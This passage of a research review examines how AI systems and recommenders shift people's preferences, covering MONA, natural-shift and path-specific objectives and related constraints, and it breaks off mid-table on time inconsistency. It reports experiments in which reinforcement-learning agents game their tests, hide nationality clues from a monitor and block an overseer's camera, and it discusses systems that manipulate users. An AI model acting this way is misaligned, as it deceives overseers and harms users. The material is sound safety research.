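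Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle matches policy iteration, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. Retraining estimates the long-term value of the current policy, and choosing the option with the highest estimate improves on that policy. With accurate enough estimates, the cycle converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period the recommender's metrics cover as its effective horizon. Real recommenders will only approximate this result, because predictions of session time are poor, users and content keep changing, and many systems re-rank their choices to add variety. Nobody has yet shown how much these factors limit the influence.

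Four years earlier, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had shown that changing the training method can undo myopia without any change to the reward. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
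| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A truly myopic agent should therefore defect, so frequent cooperation indicates that training has favoured future reward.

A simple learning method with a discount factor of zero almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier tended to score better when compared and so were copied. Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without population-based training, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it associated cooperating with the higher rewards that follow earlier cooperation.

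Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it placed at the top. Population-based training made the recommender predict clicks more accurately, but its users' interests drifted faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some drift under any training method, so the result is only that drift increased with population-based training. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

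As a remedy, they moved each learner between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to near its usual level in most conditions, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A myopic agent ignores good long-term consequences as well as bad ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose supplying the missing foresight through the reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

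rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer who foresees that clickbait will disillusion readers can give it a low rᴬ, and the recommender then shows news without looking ahead itself.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designer would not want. Converting Bob to collect his later approval is one example. Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. The agent does have such an incentive on the present approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. They say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy within a single reply.

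The short horizon matters even when the approval is good. Overseers approve of some actions only as means to an end, and an agent that planned many steps ahead to collect approval might pursue the means and neglect the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a reward that even slightly confuses means with ends leads to very poor results.

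Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same rewards but differed in how much later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs that passed them | Earned less reward in training but wrote better programs |
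| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on it | Hid clues to nationality in the summary and used them | Did about as well as possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the loan data, which the researchers generated, an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and their nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary, and summaries from both methods almost never triggered the monitor. But the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, that model's performance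 fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

In the camera task, a small grid world, they varied the horizon. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well without cheating at some horizons. A designer with an imperfect overseer may therefore want a horizon longer than one step, though this weakens the guarantee.

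In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the original data for this task and then replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple trained classifiers.

| | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back. Heath also suggests applying MONA to recommenders that gradually shift users' tastes, where the main difficulty would be making the approval reflect what users value and not just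 what engages them.

### Whose foresight replaces the agent's

To keep MONA's protection, the overseer must judge an action by its expected consequences, without observing the actual ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy used that information.

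Approval that depends on outcomes can reward a strategy nobody understands, as long as the outcome looks good. This is an argument against relying on hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used to make chatbots more honest. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight, and would use other methods to deal with deception within a step. They advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a month of conversation counted as one step, an agent could manipulate someone throughout the month while still looking only one step ahead.

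MONA limits an agent's capability because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA agents can still outperform people, since recognizing a good plan is easier than inventing one. Because of the lost capability, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended the method for much more capable systems, whose cheating people might fail to detect.

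An overseer can seek help from a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. This help lets the agent learn a wider range of strategies, but it can also make the cheating possible again. Traders who noticed the hidden clues in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

Foresight, like hindsight, doesn't settle which version of a person should give approval when the person's values may change. Natural Bob would reject the conspiracy content, while influenced Bob would approve it. An overseer employed by the developer could overrule either of them, but would then be deciding for Bob which changes in him are worth having.

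## Judging by how the person would have changed without the system

People's evaluations change whether or not they use an AI system. A designer who doesn't want to decide which changes in Bob are worth having could accept those that would have happened anyway and disregard any that the system causes. The natural-shift objective works this way. It weights the score of each self the person might have become under inaction by that self's probability:

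U = Σ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), summed over every θ and over the steps t = 0 to t = H − 1

Carroll and colleagues consider this objective as a possible remedy for reward lock-in. The standard changes over time as the person would have changed without the agent. The agent can't influence it, because the probabilities describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. Those probabilities are fixed facts of the kind that make learning uninfluenceable.

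The objective handles both versions of Alice's story. If her doctor was always going to withdraw the diagnosis, Alice would have changed her mind without the assistant, so from then on it should take her fast-food orders. It would gain nothing by hiding the doctor's letter. In the other version, soothing her worries wouldn't help it either, because without its influence, she would still want it to refuse.

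### The Bobs who might have been

If natural Bob is left alone, he stays as he is. He therefore scores every step, and the system never shows him conspiracy content.

If Bob is instead already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, inaction would return him to his natural state after one step. The objective therefore scores the first step by his influenced preferences and the rest by his natural ones. Over three steps, showing the content once and then stopping scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while constant inaction scores −80 and constant exposure −100. The system therefore delays Bob's recovery by one step, whereas the real-time and initial-reward objectives would prevent it.

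This result depends on calculating the natural course only once, when the system starts. An agent that re-plans at every step might recalculate it from Bob's present state. Influenced Bob would then score the first step of every new plan. The agent would show him the content now, planning to stop at the next step, but would then make a new plan that begins the same way. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this re-planning keeps Bob influenced permanently.

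The natural course may also be a bad one. Suppose Bob's friends are drawing him toward conspiracy theories, and let p be the probability that he would believe them by a given step if the system did nothing. The two actions then score as follows at that step:

showing the content: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

doing nothing: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Showing Bob the content gets the higher score once p exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. When p is between 35% and 50%, the system would therefore convert Bob even though he would probably have resisted his friends. The threshold is below 50% because influenced Bob has 200 points at stake at each step and natural Bob has only 110, so the threshold depends on treating their scores as comparable.

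A designer could avoid this averaging by asking what would have happened to Bob himself, given what his friends said to him. But that requires knowing much more about him than how often people like him become conspiracy theorists.

### When the natural self wants the harmful action

Without the assistant, Derek would have stayed ambitious. Every step is therefore scored by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant pushes him into poetry, just as it does under the initial-reward objective. He ends up hating his life as a poet, but the preferences he has then don't count, because he would never have developed them without the assistant.

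The news recommender fails for the same reason. If inaction means showing ordinary news, the reader would have stayed trusting. Trusting readers score clickbait higher than news, so the recommender shows clickbait at every step. The actual reader becomes disillusioned and would now prefer news, but the recommender still uses the scores of the trusting reader they would have been.

In both cases, the person changes as a side effect of giving the natural self what it wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring actions against a similar natural course and acknowledge that an agent trained this way may still systematically change the person. Forbidding any departure from the natural course would protect both Derek and the reader, but it would limit the agent's behaviour without settling who should score it.

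### Growth that needs the system

This method also disregards good changes that the system causes. Suppose a student signs up with an AI tutor to pass a mathematics exam. Without the tutor, the student would have cared only about the exam, so every lesson is scored according to that preference. After a few months, the real student has become curious and asks why a theorem is true, but the tutor would score better by returning to exam practice.

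A similar problem arises with a therapy chatbot. Suppose a client avoids people and would have continued to avoid them without help. As he recovers, he starts wanting to accept invitations, but the natural-shift objective scores the chatbot by the preferences he would have had without treatment. He would still have dreaded invitations, so help with accepting them scores low, and the mismatch grows as the therapy succeeds. The objective therefore keeps up only with changes in preferences that would have happened anyway. When a change depends on the system, the objective can keep using the person's old preferences, much as the initial-reward objective does.

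The objective allows some such growth. If the student had wanted to understand theorems from the start, the natural self would reward the tutor for explaining them. Derek's assistant pushes him into poetry by the same logic. Carroll and colleagues object that an AI with this objective wouldn't try to help people develop better than they would have alone.

### Penalizing shifts in simulated recommenders

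Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried an early version of the idea in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted platforms to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it, and to penalize the recommender for changes that differed from those the designers had reason to trust.

In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an item in the opposite direction. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one, with a higher chance of picking a better match. The user then expects future feeds to resemble the present one and tends to move toward tastes that such feeds would satisfy. The researchers adapted this last part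 from an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences.

The simulated users started with tastes near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80° and 270°, and most predictable around 270°. Predictable users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users' tastes there.

To represent the natural course, the researchers used a recommender that always offered an even mix of everything. Users' tastes stayed fairly spread out under it but drifted toward one of the two points. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users toward the other point and concentrated them there. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

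The researchers calculated the penalty by taking the engagement value of the items users chose and subtracting what those items would have been worth to the same users with "safe" tastes. They used two versions of safe tastes, the users' initial tastes and their natural tastes. The resulting objective amounts to adding up the same items' scores under the users' current, initial and natural tastes, with equal weight on each.

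| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by leading users to items that their natural selves would, on balance, have disliked. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers call the loss slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The results also can't show how well natural tastes would work as the only standard, because the penalized recommender was rewarded for satisfying initial tastes too, and it scored highest on those.

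For these figures, the researchers used the simulated users' true patterns of change. A real platform has records only of what it showed people and what they chose, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer tastes from 7,500 such simulated histories. They still had to specify how tastes lead to choices. A penalized recommender trained with the network did almost as well as the one in the table.

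The network was less reliable for auditing recommenders. It correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it estimated the unpenalized recommender's score by natural tastes at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A platform that looked only at this estimate would have wrongly concluded that the recommender suited users' natural tastes. The test also favoured the network, because half of the training histories came from a recommender that offered the even mix 80% of the time. This gave the network plenty of data resembling the natural course, more than most commercial platforms would have.

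The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they cautioned that the results might not apply to real users, whose tastes also depend on their wider beliefs about the world. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still listed studying influence incentives with real human data as important future work.

### Which inaction?

Ideally, the 2022 researchers would have defined natural change as what happens to an "omniscient" user, who can take in all the available content and has full control over how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the researchers settled for random items, which at least remove the recommender's power to choose what people see.

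Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face the same problem and disagree about the right baseline. According to Carroll and colleagues, the most common choice is probably a feed that shows the newest posts first. Others compare a recommender with a different recommender, with random items, or with no platform.

The choice can reverse the verdict. Imagine that Ella follows many friends who rarely post and two political commentators who post all day. Her platform's recommender leaves her with an interest in politics of 5 out of 10. With invented but plausible numbers, the baselines might compare like this:

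| What counts as inaction | Ella's interest in politics under it | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 8, because the commentators fill her feed | Lowers it by 3 |
| Random items from the whole platform | 3 | Raises it by 2 |
| No platform | 2 | Raises it by 3 |
| The platform's previous recommender | 5 | None |

Under the natural-shift objective, a different Ella would also score the recommender in each row. She is keen on politics and wants more of it if the baseline is a feed of the newest posts, but she hardly cares about politics if the baseline is no platform.

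Even an action that clearly counts as doing nothing can change people. In the kitchen game, inaction would presumably mean that the robot stands still, so the player, who started out caring only about plates, would have to carry the onions as well. Delivering three onions and a plate for every dish would soon make their liking for onions swing between 7/15 and 14/15. By the game's formula, anyone whose liking for onions is above ¼ would rather carry the onions than the plate. The natural-shift robot optimizes the preferences the player would have developed working alone, so it would have a reason to block the plates and steer the player toward onions.

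The starting date matters too, because today's users have already spent years with earlier recommenders, which may have pushed their tastes to extremes. A natural course that starts today takes those tastes as given. The 2022 researchers therefore also trained a model to infer from users' choices what their tastes were before they joined the platform, and then to estimate how those tastes would have developed under a different recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than their predictions of future tastes, even in a simulation where they could check both against the true tastes.

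For an assistant that someone uses every day, inaction could mean at least three things: refusing the next request, shutting down from tomorrow, or never having existed. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for three years might be lonely for months after a shutdown, but might have made other friends if the chatbot had never existed. After a shutdown, they might also switch to a competitor's chatbot, which would influence them too. Carroll and colleagues advise designers to be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define. This is sensible advice, but designers still have to choose which of these hypothetical versions of the person the objective uses to evaluate outcomes.

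## Limiting how influence happens

Some researchers have tried to restrict how a system may affect the person, whichever self does the scoring. The strictest version rules out influence entirely. Carroll and colleagues call it constrained real-time reward. The person still scores each step as they are at that step, but the agent may only use a policy π under which the person changes exactly as they would have under inaction:

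P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

The main objection to real-time reward is that it gives the agent an incentive to change the person. If the agent can't do that, the person living through a moment is a plausible judge of that moment.

### When only inaction is left

For Bob, the constraint only allows the system to do nothing, whether he is natural or influenced. Showing natural Bob conspiracy content converts him, and showing it to influenced Bob stops him from recovering. If Bob starts out influenced, inaction lets him recover without delay but scores −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 over three steps, while constant exposure would have scored 300.

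Under the same constraint, the agent leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues found that the best policy was inaction for Bob, Diana, Derek, Charlie and the news reader, where inaction for the recommender means showing ordinary news. In these examples, the agent can hardly do anything else without changing how the person develops.

An agent has more freedom when its actions affect the world but not the person's evaluations. A household robot could probably choose the best way to load a dishwasher. But the constraint requires exact equality, so even a trivial influence breaks it, and few conversations with an assistant would satisfy it. For example, it forbids an action that is worth 50 extra points to every self the person could become if that action also raises their chance of taking up chess from 10% to 10.1%.

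The constraint also rules out help that people ask for. If Alice would lose interest in her diet without support, an assistant that keeps her motivated changes her evaluations relative to inaction, so the constraint would require it to let her interest fade.

Even this strict constraint has a gap, because it compares overall probabilities and doesn't track which individuals change. Suppose half of a recommender's users live in cities and half in the countryside, and half of each group would become conspiracy theorists if the system did nothing. A system that converted every city user and protected every rural one, with the same timing, would satisfy the constraint because the overall probabilities would stay the same, even though it decided the outcome for every user.

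### Scoring actions as if they left the person alone

In their 2022 work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues allow influence but stop the agent from gaining by it. They designed the method for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to rank them from best to worst, and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage. The designer divides the state into a delicate part, z, and a robust part, s, and then proceeds as follows:

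1. Draw a causal graph. Arrows run from the agent's action to the next robust state and the next delicate state. The two parts of the state affect each other over time, and both affect the reward.
2. From the present step onwards, remove every arrow through which the action could reach the delicate state, either directly or by way of the robust state.
3. Choose a default action, ā, and a policy for the agent's later actions. Estimate how the delicate state would develop after the default action. This is its natural value.
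4. Score each possible action, a, by the total reward it would bring if the robust state responded to it while the delicate state kept its natural value.

In symbols, with U as the total reward:

score of a = E[U, with action a and with z as it would be under ā]

The altered graph has no path from the action through the delicate state to the reward. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, by Everitt and colleagues' test.

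Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent must push them into a river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns the 10 points. A path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay where they are, which makes the short route worthless, so it takes the long one.

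The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If it accidentally pushed the person into the river, it then took the short path, which was now clear. The agent responds to changes in the delicate state, but it doesn't plan to cause them.

The method also solves a problem from the kitchen game, where a robot serving the player's initial preferences blocked the onions because carrying one would change what the player did next. A path-specific robot can take the player's present tastes as the natural value and forecast the player's behaviour as if those tastes will last. This forecast is wrong, but it removes the robot's reason to block the onions, because under it blocking them gains nothing and loses a little help with the dish.

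The outcome is worse for Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. The system scores each action by his taste at that moment, so it keeps him a conspiracy theorist, just as re-planning with initial reward does.

### When side effects do the damage

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which users grow more interested in the topics they see. They treated these interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as robust. Population-based training compares recommenders to decide which to copy, and for this comparison the researchers scored each recommender by how users with natural interests would have responded. They tried three estimates of those interests: the users' initial interests, the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, and a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic gained a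 little appeal at every step.

All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moved learners between copies of the environment, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it. The remedy had made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often.

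None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose topics entirely at random changed users' interests somewhat.

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. The users' interests in the simulation were not stable in this sense.

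An example with invented numbers shows when stability matters. Suppose a recommender chooses between calm and inflammatory videos. Each inflammatory video makes the user 1 percentage point more likely to click on the next one, while calm videos change nothing.

| Chance of a click at first | Ordinary long-term recommender shows | Path-specific recommender shows |
|---|---|---|
| Calm 55%, inflammatory 50% | Inflammatory videos | Calm videos |
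| Calm 50%, inflammatory 55% | Inflammatory videos | Inflammatory videos |

In the first case, an ordinary recommender that plans more than 11 videos ahead gives up a few clicks to develop the user's taste for inflammatory material. The path-specific recommender has no incentive to do this. In the second case, the user prefers the inflammatory videos from the start, so both recommenders show them. After 20 videos, the chance of a click has risen to 75% with either recommender. Removing the incentive helps only when the harmful influence requires the agent to give something up first.

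Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and face pressure from many directions. That argument is weaker for someone who discusses politics mainly with one chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove stability. Anything that deliberate action can harm will be unstable under some possible behaviour, so designers have to judge how stable it is in each setting.

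Drawing the graph also involves moral choices. Farquhar and colleagues classed loyalty as robust because they assumed a platform may fairly earn it through good service. Loyalty to a companion chatbot could mean emotional dependence, so a designer might want to class it as delicate. The graph also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A path-specific tutor would get no credit for making a student curious about mathematics, though it might do so by accident.

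### Five limits on how far a person may change

Kanwal and Tran treat influence as natural and unavoidable. Their proposed system estimates the person's well-being over the whole interaction and tries to improve it, but it may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. They call these constraints meta-preferences, although they propose them on users' behalf.

| Constraint | What it requires | What the designer must decide |
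|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | How to measure conflict and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | The person isn't too dissatisfied when looking back | When they look back and which alternatives they consider |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay near a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
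| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind the person's preferences don't become less accurate | What counts as good evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want | How sure it must be before acting more decisively |

For inner coherence, let D_coh measure the conflict between the layers of a person's preferences at time t, given the state of the world, xₜ, and the person's beliefs, bₜ. The constraint limits the total:

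Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε_coh, summed over the steps t = 0 to t = T

Here γ discounts later conflict and ε_coh is the amount of conflict the designer will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support their family but whose long hours harm family life. A system could restore coherence by helping the person change how they work.

The formula also allows a worse solution. Suppose each day on which Alice craves fast food and resists counts as 1 unit of conflict, with no discounting. If an assistant honestly supports her through a year of daily cravings, the total is 365 units. If it instead takes ten days to soothe her worries, until she no longer cares about her diet, the total is 10. Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer to adjust everyday goals to fit deeper commitments, but the formula doesn't include that preference.

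Reflective endorsement applies to the whole course of events, τ, as the person judges it at the end:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is high if the person's final self would have preferred some readily available alternative. This gives the final self a veto, which again raises the question of which moment's preferences to use.

Bob's case shows how weak this veto can be. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction by how many points the final self thinks the system lost compared with its best policy. Over three steps, a system that never shows the content leaves natural Bob with nothing to regret, and one that always shows it leaves influenced Bob equally satisfied, so both pass. But if the system shows the content once and then stops, natural Bob counts a total of −80 when he could have had 30, a loss of 110. Once the system has shown Bob the first video, it can satisfy the constraint more easily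 by keeping him influenced than by letting him recover.

Kanwal and Tran note that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period. The designer would then have to choose the period. Even so, reflective endorsement is less dangerous than final reward, because it gives the system no extra points for converting Bob.

### A limit on the amount of influence

Bounded influence relaxes the exact equality in constrained real-time reward. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

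Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where d is a measure of distance. The designer sets a limit B on the sum of these gaps over time and a limit δ_max on the gap at any single step. The baseline need not be inaction. For an educational system, it could be the effect of a human tutor. Alice's assistant could then help her stick to her diet, provided it didn't change her too much.

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. If a recommender pushes half its users to the political left and half equally far to the right, the average stays the same and Δ is zero. Carroll and colleagues' equality would detect this, because the distribution has changed.

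The sum also penalizes lasting changes more than temporary ones. Over 100 steps, a permanent shift of 1 unit that starts at once uses up 100 units of the limit, while a shift of 5 units that lasts 10 steps uses up 50. An insight that someone keeps for life could therefore use up more of the limit than a short-lived obsession.

We also learn little about how influence happened by measuring its amount. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations would have allowed the eight weeks of covert persuasion but ruled out the single open conversation, which changed attitudes more than ten times as much.

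Epistemic integrity comes closer to regulating the method. For each belief b that affects the person's preferences, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

The constraint covers only factual errors, and Kanwal and Tran advise applying it cautiously where reliable evidence is scarce. It would prevent Bob's conversion if the content works by giving him false beliefs, but not if he already half believes the theories and the content only makes them more exciting. It could also rule out a harmless simplification in a lesson, since each belief has to satisfy the constraint at every step.

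Kanwal and Tran describe empowerment only in words. Researchers often measure it by how strongly a person's actions affect what can happen next. If Alice's assistant wasn't sure whether she still wanted to diet, it would avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling a course of treatment.

The five constraints can conflict. Correcting a false belief may greatly change someone's preferences, so epistemic integrity can favour a step that bounded influence forbids. Kanwal and Tran don't claim their list is the only correct one. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. The designer then has to decide which changes would be improvements.

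### Which changes of value are legitimate?

That decision could rest on a general account of which changes are legitimate. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable, as the first step in a series on what she calls the value change problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Constrained real-time reward avoids causing illegitimate changes by giving up on many legitimate ones as well.

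One way to identify legitimate changes in preference is to look at how they happen, since any verdict on the result depends on whether the earlier or later self gives it. Someone who suspects they are missing something in opera and keeps attending until they enjoy it has directed the change and could have stopped at any time. Someone who comes to enjoy opera because their video feed gradually fills with clips of it has directed the change much less, though they can still close the app.

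These two features can conflict. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, she was directing her own development but also giving up some of her power to change course. A designer who values self-direction more than the freedom to change course would hold her to that request, while one with the opposite priority would release her from it.

After his conversion, Bob could stop watching at any moment, but he no longer wants to. If this counts as being able to change course, his conversion passes that part of the test. If it doesn't, the test must also cover whether he can still think critically about what he is watching, and somebody has to decide how much critical thinking is enough.

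Sharma and colleagues set criteria for these judgments when they looked for distorted values in conversations with Claude. The criteria allow an AI to help someone articulate values they already held, or to correct a factual mistake even if the person then adjusts their values as a result. They also accept cases in which the user considers the AI's view but reaches their own conclusion. These distinctions are useful, but some depend on the judgment they are meant to guide, such as the one between genuine learning and "inappropriate adoption" of values. The criteria also cover only influence within a single interaction, so they could miss a change that builds up over months of separate conversations.

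*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences contain too little information to support such distinctions. Someone might rank their career above their relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking would look the same. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences for bias, missing information or addiction, and have added preferences about preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must still decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and that preferences can't settle this. The same objection applies to Kanwal and Tran's thresholds and baselines.

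Their alternative is to represent people's reasons as well as their choices. A system would record, for instance, that someone values health because they want to be present for their children. It could then distinguish a change the person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. Alice's assistant could then consider her reasons as well as her two contradictory instructions. But a capable persuader can supply new reasons too, and after being influenced, Bob could probably explain at length why he wants conspiracy content. Edelman and colleagues say such models are still mostly theoretical.

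*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. The standards for a tutor could allow it to change what a student cares about, while those for a news recommender might not. This approach could distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's recommender even though their numbers are identical, because people expect a trainer to push them. It is hardest to apply to new roles such as AI companion, where few settled expectations exist and many of the people negotiating may already be attached to the systems.

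### What experiments on people could check

Researchers have barely tested these limits on people. Carroll and colleagues worked with small hypothetical cases, Farquhar and colleagues used simulated users, and Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment. Sharma and colleagues applied their criteria to real conversations, but only to detect harm afterwards. They did not train a system to avoid it.

Bounded influence would be the easiest to test. A company could randomly assign some users to a system and others to the baseline, ask both groups about their preferences over several months, and compare the averages. Velez and colleagues' experiment had this structure. The company would still have to choose which preferences to ask about, and the questions might influence the answers.

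Path-specific objectives are harder to test. A recommendation affects what a user does next, which can raise the system's score directly and can also change the user's tastes. An experiment can measure the combined effect on the score, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that beyond a single step, no experiment can isolate the part that doesn't pass through the user's tastes. That would require observing how someone responded to the recommendation while their tastes developed as if they had never seen it. Designers can calculate that part in a simulation, or estimate it with further assumptions about how people change. A randomized trial could therefore show that a chatbot had shifted its users' views by less than an agreed amount, but not how much the chatbot's score had depended on the shift.

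## What theories of human time inconsistency offer

Economists studied people who abandon their own plans long before recommender systems existed. For example, someone sets an alarm for six and switches it off when it rings, or resolves every month to start saving next month. These people disagree with their earlier selves about what they should do, even though no AI system has changed them.

### Why most plans don't last

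Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over time and can revise the plan at any date. At date τ, the person values a plan by the sum

Σ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t), over all dates t

Here u is the utility of consuming the amount C(t) at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. (Strotz used continuous time, but the argument is the same.) A person may care more about champagne on their birthday than on other days. That preference belongs in u, and it doesn't make them change their plans, because it stays the same as the birthday gets closer. The weight λ does change as a date approaches.

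The best plan balances the dates so that moving a little consumption from one to another brings no gain. As time passes, the balance holds only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same:

λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0), and so on for each later pair

If λ(0) is 1 and λ(1) is k, then λ(2) must be k², and in general λ(t) = kᵗ. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the "harmony case". With any other λ, the person will generally want to revise the plan later, even if everything turns out as expected.

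The result assumes that the weight depends only on distance in time. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) gives the more general condition. People keep their plans if the weight they give at date t to a later date s has the form σ(s)/σ(t), where σ(s) is the fixed importance of date s. Exponential discounting is the only rule of this form that depends on distance alone.

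Strotz supposed that most people give too much weight to whatever is close, which is why they decide to quit smoking after the weekend.

### A workout that is always better tomorrow

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, represented this tendency with a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised for how one generation values the next:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

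The factor δ represents ordinary exponential discounting. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything in the future. Economists call this present bias.

*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) illustrates time inconsistency with a choice between exercising and napping. Suppose that, compared with a nap, a workout lowers utility by 6 on the day and brings a health benefit of 10 the next day. Let β be ½ and δ be 1.

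| When the person decides | Value of working out on Tuesday |
|---|---|
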